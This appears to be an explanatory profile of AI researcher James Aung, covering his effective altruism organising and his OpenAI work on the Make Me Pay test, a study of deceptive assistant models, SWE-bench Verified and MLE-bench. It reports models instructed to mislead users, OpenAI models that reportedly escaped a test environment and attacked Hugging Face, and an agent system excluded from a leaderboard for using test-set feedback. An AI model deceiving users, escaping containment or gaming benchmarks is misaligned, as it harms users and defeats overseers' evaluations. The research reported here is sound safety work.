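# James Aung: from effective altruism organising at Oxford to AI evaluations at OpenAI

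## Student organising, the Global Challenges Project and a machine learning safety course

James Aung is an AI researcher who came to the field through student organising. He organised the effective altruism group at Oxford University, worked for the Global Challenges Project, which introduced students to large-scale risks, and in 2023 helped run an online course in machine learning safety. He later moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench, three tests of AI systems.

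Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and encourages people to act on the findings. Many of its members work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and see advanced AI as one possible source. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

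### Oxford and the Global Challenges Project

The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, lists Aung as the organiser of Oxford University Effective Altruism but does not give the dates he held the role. The group's main goals were to help students pursue high-impact careers and to give its members a lively social life. Oxford SU, the university's students' union, describes the group as part of a movement that looks for the world's most pressing problems and the best ways to tackle them.

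His role as a community organiser alone also does not prove that he studied at Oxford, since some organisers in the movement are paid staff. Aung has written about feeling distant from his peers at university, but he did not name the university or his subject.

Aung next appears at the Global Challenges Project. He opened a long forum reply to an essay of May 2022 as "James from the Global Challenges Project", without giving a job title, and the reply is listed on Aung's forum profile. Emma Abele, who had earlier started a student group at Brown University, wrote in an undated biography that she had worked on starting the project. According to *Meet the team*, the staff list of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bella Forristal was part of the co-founding team and had also worked in movement building at Effective Altruism Oxford. Neither biography mentions Aung, who may have been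 a founder or may have joined later.

The Global Challenges Project was best known for its three-day workshops for students. It charged nothing for one held in Berkeley, California, over a Thanksgiving break, and offered help with travel costs. Students studied the arguments about existential risk from AI and biotechnology, and met professionals who work on both.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a grant of $687,589 for several kinds of community building, including a summer programme for leaders of student groups and a scheme that paired newer members of the movement with experienced ones. This is probably the March 2023 support that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it recommended a further $441,000 for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology.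 Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project* reproduces the text of a later award, which suggests that the second grant dates from March 2024. Neither grant description mentions Aung. He was already involved with the machine learning course by the spring of 2023, so the grants and the workshops they paid for cannot count as his work.

### The exchange with Theo Hawking

Most of what Aung has posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is brief and practical. He has posted advice on hiring a remote assistant, a correction to a broken link in a text on AI safety, and a transcript of a talk by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On 12 May 2022, Theo Hawking published *Bad omens in current community building*, and Aung replied as a member of the Global Challenges Project. His reply is far longer than his usual posts and is his fullest account there of what student organising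 is for and how it goes wrong.

"Community building" is the movement's name for recruiting and supporting members. Hawking arrived at university already knowing the movement's ideas, but the local group was an immediate disappointment. It advertised walks with a committee member who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice, which reminded Hawking of student religious societies. Friends had similar stories. One raised objections in the first session of an introductory course; the organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built the rest of the course on the claims he had disputed. Another went into a career the movement recommends but stayed outside the movement because she felt that nobody could half-join.

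Hawking argued from these cases that student organising is subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Organisers wanted to produce "highly engaged EAs", people deeply committed to the movement and its ideas. Such people are fairly easy to count, while those who leave are hard to count and rarely explain why. Senior figures may have in mind a larger movement that also reasons and coordinates well, but second-year university students come to see the goal as making other people enthusiastic, and they judge success by a higher headcount at the end of the year.

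Hawking imagined two newcomers at a first session. Alice has met many people with strange and persuasive ideas, so she suspends judgement and disputes some of the assumptions. Nobody really answers her. Bob is aimless, would like someone to tell him what to do with his life, and finds the arguments overwhelming. An organiser whose job is to bring in ten more committed members will prefer to spend the evening with Bob. That may be the right choice in a single case, but repeated across many groups it fills the movement with people like Bob, some of whom become organisers and recruit in the same way. Fast growth makes this worse, because in a movement that doubles every year, half the members have belonged for less than a year.

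The loss would matter most if the Alices have skills that the movement lacks, and Hawking suspected that they do. A forum of leaders had ranked the movement's talent gaps and placed government and policy expertise, management, judgement about priorities, entrepreneurship and one-to-one social skills above technical AI expertise. Hawking guessed that people who excel in some of these areas are slower to accept a new worldview. Hawking made an exception for AI safety, where one person doing the work seemed worth more than a hundred sympathetic machine learning researchers who kept their old careers.

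Aung began by restating all of this at length and asking Hawking to correct him. He then accepted every piece of advice he had picked out of the essay, such as seeking criticism from people whom the movement had put off and watching for social pressure to agree. But he disagreed about the cause. His impression was that most organisers were overstretched students with several hours a week for the group and a degree to finish, so they did what was easier and talked to people who already agreed rather than working through a sceptic's objections. He doubted that many were trying to maximise a metric. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, had a measure of high engagement, but Aung found it vague, and the organisers he had talked to did not seem to be trying hard to raise it. Most groups struck him as too small and chaotic to optimise for anything in particular. He acknowledged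 that his impression was limited and asked for anecdotes to the contrary. He wrote that it would be "super bad" if funders were pressing organisers for converts.

These diagnoses suggest opposite remedies. Aung concluded that student groups needed more resources so that their organisers would have time for Alice. On Hawking's account, more resources can make the problem worse when they come with an expectation of growth and go to people who have known the movement for only a few months.

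Aung's explanation covers part of what Hawking described. It accounts well for the unanswered objection, because a facilitator with a fixed session plan and an essay due the next day will thank the objector and move on. It also refutes the crudest version of Hawking's argument, in which organisers deliberately maximise a funder's statistic, but the argument does not need that version. A shared feeling that a good year is one with more converts would be enough to steer people towards Bob, even in a group that keeps no statistics.

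Aung's own experience also suggests this. He wrote that as a newcomer he was fervent about outreach and did "a pretty bad job" of it. There was so much suffering in the world, and the movement's conclusions seemed so obvious, that he could not understand why others disagreed, or agreed and then did nothing. He argued back and made little progress. In his account, conviction was enough to cause these problems without a shortage of time or a target. An organiser with the same conviction and twice the time might only have had more of these arguments.

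Commenters on the essay also raised an awkward point about Aung's employer, the Global Challenges Project. Hawking had objected to organisers reading introductory talks from prepared scripts and recording details of conversations in a contact database without asking. When one reader asked for an example of a script, another pointed to the project's handbook, which offered a ready-made transcript of an introductory talk. The project encouraged organisers to adapt it, and some readers saw nothing wrong with a standard talk. A busy student would welcome one, which fits Aung's account of the problem. Aung did not discuss scripts in his reply, and he had no immediate view on databases and book giveaways beyond a dislike of the business jargon.

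Other readers offered anecdotal evidence of their own. One had spoken to organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Pennsylvania and Columbia, and found most of them well aware that engagement is different from ability. They tended to set targets for good research, jobs and new projects. This supports Aung, although, as the reader noted, organisers may talk differently in other company. Another reader had met organisers who knew about the problems but found it too unpleasant to tell friends in other groups that their methods were doing harm. Neither Hawking nor Aung had considered this cause.

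A community builder who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 gave the only figures. On a day when perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 students passed through a freshers' fair, people at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three saying that effective altruism was a cult. That is one or two per cent of the students, and it is a minimum because it includes only remarks made within earshot. It doesn't show whether the students who made them were Alices. A sceptical reader replied that a few sarcastic teenagers were poor grounds for changing course, and that Alice and Bob were pure speculation. The reader argued that one could as easily invent a Cindy, who was independent-minded and drawn to the movement, and a Dennis, who was aimless and drawn to some other table.

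That objection is fair, and it applies to Aung's tired organiser as much as to Hawking's zealous one. Both types surely exist, but finding out which does more damage would take systematic evidence from people who left. To start collecting it cheaply, Hawking suggested giving pizza to people who drop out of the introductory course in exchange for their honest opinions.

Aung and Hawking largely agreed on what organisers should do. Aung accepted that the movement can look like a cult, which he attributed to its heavy emphasis on outreach and the intensity with which its members take its ideas. He wanted to keep the intensity. At university he had felt disillusioned because so much in the world was wrong and many of his friends did not seem to notice or care, and meeting people who took personal responsibility for improving it had inspired him. But he wanted organisers to put less pressure on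 listeners. As he now saw it, their job is to give people the chance to hear the ideas and engage with them, and whether people agree is up to them. An organiser who accepts that some people will say no is better able to help others make up their own minds. He also endorsed Hawking's suggestion of asking people outside the movement whether a practice seems weird. Above all he recommended patience, writing that "A patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade." He thought that organisers who feel the stakes are enormous will hurry, and that hurrying leads to sloppy reasoning or even deceit.

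Aung's last proposal was for more groups devoted to a single cause or activity, such as effective giving, rationality, entrepreneurship, animal welfare or AI alignment. A student could then take part in one without signing up to a whole worldview, which Hawking's friend had thought impossible. The Cambridge community builder had come to prefer such groups for much the same reason. This is the strongest of Aung's suggestions because it would help whichever diagnosis is correct. Sceptics would have a specific subject to examine, and everyone would have less to commit to. It has a drawback that he did not mention, which is that a student who joins an AI group may never compare AI with other causes, and comparing causes was the movement's original purpose.

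The Global Challenges Project, which employed him, later moved some way in this direction. Its Thanksgiving workshop was for students interested in effective altruism. When it advertised six workshops for 2025, it offered students a deeper understanding of AI safety and biosecurity and did not mention effective altruism in its opening pitch. No evidence connects that change to Aung's reply, and his call for AI alignment groups does not show that he ever ran one.

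### Intro to ML Safety

By 2023 Aung was working on a programme about one technical subject, which was close to what he had asked for. Intro to ML Safety was an eight-week course from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. ("ML" stands for machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns from data.) Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave the lectures, and participants could receive a $500 stipend. Aung's forum profile includes the announcements of two runs, one for spring 2023 and one for a virtual programme from 12 June to 14 August. He was the named contact for participants.

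The course dealt with research problems and assumed some knowledge of machine learning. It began with hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that studies how accidents happen. It then covered robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it. In the monitoring unit, students learned ways to detect anomalies, hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, and abilities that emerge unplanned. The alignment material included honesty in models and machine ethics, and a unit on systemic safety covered using machine learning to strengthen the world around AI, for example in cyberdefence and institutional decision-making. Existential risk came last, after the technical material, so a student could learn most of the syllabus without first accepting the arguments that Hawking's Alice had wanted to dispute.

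## OpenAI's Preparedness team and SWE-bench Verified

Aung's earliest documented work for OpenAI is Make Me Pay, a test from 2023, the same year as the machine learning course. In the test, one language model tries to persuade another, which stands in for a human target, to hand over money. *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists Aung as one of the test's seven authors.

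Aung also co-authored that 2024 paper, the first research paper listed under his name. It lists his affiliation as OpenAI, with the note "Work performed while a contractor for OpenAI." The wording suggests his status had changed by the time the paper appeared in July 2024, but the note does not give his new status. None of these early credits shows when he started or whether or when he became an employee.

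### Misleading assistants

The paper is about how far a language model can mislead someone who relies on it for information. Hou and colleagues used language models instead of human participants. One model, the User, answered four-option multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories from a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Before answering, the User could consult another model, the Assistant, which had the story and an answer to the question. To imitate a person short of time, the researchers showed the User only a summary of 300 to 400 words, an excerpt of 2,000 tokens, or none of the story.

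They compared three versions of the Assistant. The truthful version had the correct answer and instructions to be helpful. The Subtle Lying version had the correct answer and instructions to steer the User away from it. For the Wrong Answer version, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random, told the Assistant it was correct, and asked it to help.

GPT-4 played the Assistant, and either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo played the User. Compared with the truthful Assistant, Subtle Lying lowered the User's accuracy by 3.6 to 7 percentage points, and Wrong Answer lowered it by 15.2 to 23 points. The 23-point drop came from an Assistant that nobody had told to deceive, though the paper presents it as a result about deception. That Assistant had the story and argued for a false answer without being told to doubt it, so it was closer to a misinformed expert than to a liar. The Assistant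 told to lie lowered accuracy much less, and Hou and colleagues thought safety training might be the reason.

When Users in the Wrong Answer condition made a mistake, they chose the planted answer more than half the time, compared with one in three by chance. The rate was above 60% for Users who saw none of the story and lower for those who saw a summary or an excerpt, so extra context gave partial protection. Users with a deceptive Assistant were still at least 16.2% more accurate than Users who worked alone, so they were getting useful information from it. The experiment is weak evidence about how human readers would fare, because the Users were not people and had no warning that the Assistant might be unreliable.

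### The Preparedness team

Persuasion was then one of the dangers OpenAI's Preparedness team tracked. Roth (2023), in *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*, reported the team's creation in October 2023. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT, led the team. Its job was to evaluate, forecast and find ways to contain catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models.

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards a model needs. Under that version, OpenAI rated risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second version, published in April 2025, tracks three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI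 removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks and long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further research.

Tests of engineering skill matter under both versions of the framework. A model would rely largely on writing and fixing software to copy itself to another server or speed up the research behind its successor, and a company can measure that skill before the model can do either. In the 2023 framework, the ability to complete software engineering tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" level for model autonomy. The 2025 framework sets the "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

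Aung's clearest link to this programme is SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI agents can fix real software bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), published that August as part of the company's Preparedness work, lists him as one of six equal contributors. Madry is the last of the sixteen authors, who thank the Preparedness team for its support. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on testing the company's main model that year, also includes Aung in its long author list. An unrelated paper, *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025), reproduces that list in its references, in alphabetical order and without roles.

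Aung is not listed under "Preparedness Evaluations" in OpenAI's credits for o1, its first reasoning model. Five of his SWE-bench Verified co-authors are, but only one of them, Neil Chowdhury, was among the six equal contributors to SWE-bench Verified. Aung worked on Preparedness evaluations, but these credits do not establish that he belonged to the team.

The *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree about whether the team still exists. In August 2026 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for the framework's three categories report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper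 has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI does not dispute that different people are now responsible for biological and cyber risk, so the disagreement is largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

The reported change came at a sensitive time. In July, Stan (2026) had reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety with research and that Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, was leaving. OpenAI models had also escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web pointed out that no single team now sees every risk together, but that analysts may do better work when they sit beside the engineers. In early August OpenAI slowed the release of a model because its cyber capabilities had reached the critical threshold, so the process could still stop a release after the reported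 break-up.

### How SWE-bench grades a bug fix

In 2024 the Preparedness team was unsure whether it could trust its tests. One candidate for measuring autonomy was SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues had released in 2023. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects.

Each task began as an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer later resolved it with a pull request, a set of changes containing the fix and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the files without access to the tests.

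Two groups of tests then run on the edited code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the human programmer's version, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. Tests in the second pass on both versions, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Nobody reads its code, which makes grading easy and repeatable, but the programmers who wrote the tests were checking their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one.

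A SWE-bench score also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and 28.3% with one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that a risk assessment has to allow for improvements that outsiders may build around a model, and that evaluations need repeating even after training ends.

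Faulty tasks can hide a model's ability in the same way. OpenAI found three kinds of fault: vague issue descriptions, tests that reject valid solutions, and software environments so hard to set up that tests fail whatever the agent does. The authors thank Tao Lin, who first pointed out many of these faults.

One of the tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a text-processing function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, because the code always uses `copy=False`. "Is there anything I am missing?" the user asked. The natural fix is to pass the user's choice through, so that `copy=True` has an effect. This fixes the reported bug but fails the hidden test.

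The project's maintainers instead decided to phase the setting out. Their test checks that the function issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is due for removal, whenever someone uses `copy`. The warning must match theirs word for word, including the version in which support will end. They settled the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot read, so the agent would have to guess both their decision and their exact sentence to pass the test.

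### Screening the tasks

To find such cases, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used these to test each recruit. Three developers then examined each task separately. They scored problems with the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 being serious enough to discard the task. They also estimated how long an experienced programmer would need for the fix.

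OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores, so one severe score was enough to remove a task. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had issue descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might fail a correct solution. With other serious problems included, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many tasks as it could that would take over an hour and chose the rest at random.

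These rates partly reflect the strict rule. If each developer had independently objected to the tests in 27% of tasks, the rule would have removed about 61% of all tasks. The developers' judgements were surely not independent, but the published rates still overstate how many tasks were broken. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred to lose good tasks rather than keep bad ones.

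GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, using Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds OpenAI tried. Some of that gain could have come from an easier mix of tasks, since only 45 of the 500 would take a programmer more than an hour. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar difficulty, averaging over several scaffolds, and found that scores had still risen. The increase was clearest in the two easiest difficulty levels, which had the most tasks. This supports the claim that the original benchmark had underestimated what models could do.

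If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the filter, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks to reach 16% overall. So some of the discarded tasks were solvable, but a much smaller share than of those OpenAI kept. Jimenez and Yang collaborated on the new version, which came with a more reliable system for running the tests. The credits don't distinguish Aung's work from that of the other five equal contributors.

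### Why OpenAI stopped using it

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

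The first was that many faulty tests had survived the screening. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. The tests for one task, from the code-checking tool pylint, load a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name crashes before any test runs.

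In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue did not mention. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for a strong model. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score one could expect from skill alone.

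The second reason was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers and can inflate the model's score. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that this was likely, since the tasks come from public code. It began to suspect contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

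To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce material it had memorised. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix from a short hint.

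This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples and did not say how many tasks each model remembered. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply the function name or setting that an unfair test requires, while an equally able model that has not seen it fails. OpenAI reported evidence of this effect. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark, although it still runs 484 of the tasks.

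OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement for the time being, and reports results on its public portion. The same probing of models found contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This improvement may be temporary, since public tasks can enter the training data of later models. The other objection to SWE-bench Verified was that its tests can reject correct solutions, and the announcement included no audit of SWE-bench Pro for this problem.

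For the longer term, OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private, as in its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers grade the work. Private tasks are less likely to leak, and reviewers can accept good solutions that nobody anticipated. But people have to write and grade everything, work that SWE-bench avoided by taking its tasks and tests from GitHub.

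## MLE-bench: testing agents on Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, tests whether AI agents can do machine learning engineering, which involves preparing data, training models and improving them by experiment. Like SWE-bench, it takes its tasks from public sources, in this case 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Kaggle keeps the final rankings, so researchers can compare an agent with the people who entered.

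*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) lists Aung fourth among its twelve authors. It describes the first seven as equal contributors listed in random order, so his position does not indicate how much he did. Chan and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They proposed the benchmark as one measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

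### From competition to score

The team started with 5,673 finished competitions. They dropped those run by Kaggle's users, which get less vetting, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They wanted tasks that resemble current machine learning work and that they could grade on their own machines. The final 75 include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and detecting ink on ancient scrolls.

MLE-bench also grades its 75 competitions by the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training. Of these, 22 are low complexity (under two hours), 38 are medium and 15 are high (over ten hours). Running all 75 once can take 1,800 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used to train models, so many researchers run only the 22 low-complexity competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite.

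An agent receives the competition's description and data, and has up to 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It writes code, trains a model, runs the model on test examples whose answers it cannot see, and submits a file of predictions. A tool checks the file's format but gives no score. The rules forbid the agent from writing predictions from its own knowledge or looking up other people's solutions.

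Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually holding back 10% as a new test set. A local program scores the predictions with the competition's metric and finds where that score would have ranked on Kaggle's final leaderboard. The rank is hypothetical because the human competitors earned their scores on a different test set. The team checked that sample submissions scored similarly on both test sets. This check is more reassuring for large datasets than for small ones. The scroll competition, for example, had three training samples, and one of them became the new test set.

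The rank then determines the medal, under Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

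In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent must finish 200th or better to win bronze, 100th for silver and 14th for gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

The rules are meant to make medals equally hard to win in every competition, but bronze is much easier to win in a small one. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives team counts for six of the Lite competitions, four of which had fewer than 250 teams. Only 50 teams entered the one on detecting insults in online comments, so 20th place, a little above the median, wins bronze there. A medium-complexity competition on telling icebergs from ships drew 3,330 teams, and bronze there requires a place in the top tenth.

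### The 2024 results

Chan and colleagues first ran GPT-4o with three different scaffolds. AIDE, built for Kaggle competitions, drafts several solutions and keeps debugging and improving the promising ones. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB. Runs with those two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score.

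With AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of its attempts, compared with 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Its lead over GPT-4o was due in good part to making valid submissions more often, in 82.8% of attempts against 54.9%. Counting only valid submissions, o1-preview won medals about 20% of the time and GPT-4o about 16%.

More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. In a Kaggle competition with 2,000 human teams, only 14 of the 200 medals are gold. An agent as skilled as a typical human medallist would win mostly bronze, so o1-preview was probably very strong in a few competitions and far from a medal in most. It averaged seven golds, and Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title, but Chan and colleagues warned that the comparison is loose.

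They also measured the benefit of repeated attempts with a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. Suppose an agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them won medals. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random include no medal. If 2 of 16 attempts won medals, one attempt has a 12.5% chance and eight have a 76.7% chance. The benchmark's figure is the average over all competitions. For o1-preview it rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview achieved with one.

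Pass@k assumes that somebody can pick out the winning attempt. A developer can compare attempts on data held back from training, but the results are an imperfect guide to performance on the hidden test. For example, AIDE's medal count sometimes fell in longer runs because it had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours increased GPT-4o's score from 8.7% to 11.8%. Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, both within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. All three kinds of agent planned poorly for their machines' limits, and some overloaded the memory or disk, which ended their runs.

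### Contamination and plagiarism

Kaggle's data and many winning solutions are public, so contamination was a worry. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset that is not in the benchmark.

Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether having seen the competitions in training affected scores. They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it assigned to each token of the competition page and of the five most popular discussion posts. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

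To catch copying, the researchers ran a plagiarism detector that compared medal-winning code with up to 50 leading public solutions for each competition. No submission exceeded the 60% similarity threshold for human review. They also used a tool based on GPT-4o mini to search the medal-winning runs for broken rules. It flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview for writing predictions by hand, but human reviewers judged every case a false alarm.

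These checks make wholesale copying unlikely but are weaker at detecting subtler kinds of memorisation. The rewritten description of a chemistry competition kept the original file names and the distinctive column name `scalar_coupling_constant`, so a model could still have recognised it. An effect of about two percentage points, roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's score, would also fall within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that reuse of a winner's general strategy is hard to detect, and they made no guarantees about future models. Their two contamination experiments did not cover even o1-preview. Since newer models have recalled fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a clean result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about scores in 2026.

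Some tasks also leak their answers. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, one field in the data reveals the outcome. At least three other competitions have similar leaks. OpenAI has left the fixes for a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating the existing leaderboard.

### What a medal is worth

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that Kaggle competitions differ from real AI research because they supply a clear problem, clean and documented data, and a metric to optimise. In research, they wrote, "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem." They argued that the benchmark still covers skills needed in research, such as handling large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that the emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats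 may draw attention away from understanding of machine learning itself. This objection has some support, since a large share of o1-preview's lead came from valid submissions.

The comparison with humans is also uneven. In the insults competition, which dates from 2012, an agent can download and adapt language models released years later. Human entrants, however, often had weeks or months, and could usually submit several times a day and see a score. Chan and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that comparisons with human baselines "are not apples-to-apples". The age of the tasks also seems to matter. The 2024 agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, which were often harder as well.

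Medals are also a coarse measure. In one Lite competition, on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0 and take all the medals. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a score of 0.99996 wins no medal, although it beats 87.7% of teams. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that much of their apparent saturation came from reducing each result to pass or fail. Hu recommends graded credit, which would separate agents with the same medal results.

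### Scores in 2026

Scores have more than quadrupled since 2024. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's ScienceFlow Team, 2026) reproduced the official leaderboard in August, with Famou-Agent 2.0 at the top with 64.4%. Several papers report higher scores, the highest being 76.0% in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Main model | Hardware and time | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | One A10 GPU, 24 hours | 16.9% |
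| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | A800, 24 hours | 64.4% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | H200, 12 hours | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Up to two GPUs, 24 hours | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A100, 48 hours | 76.0% |

A system called Disarray had reached 77.8% in February, but the main leaderboard now excludes it because it used feedback from the test set.

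Small gaps in the table mean little. Pro² Agent's results come from one run at each time limit, which won medals in 53 and 57 competitions respectively. ScienceFlow's three runs won medals in 54, 53 and 51. Chen and colleagues caution that the systems differ in model, hardware and running time. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another agent, leaves out the public leaderboard for that reason.

Newer models have brought moderate gains when the scaffold stayed the same. Famou-Agent 2.0 rose from 59.6% to 64.4% when its developers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and MLEvolve gained four points with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

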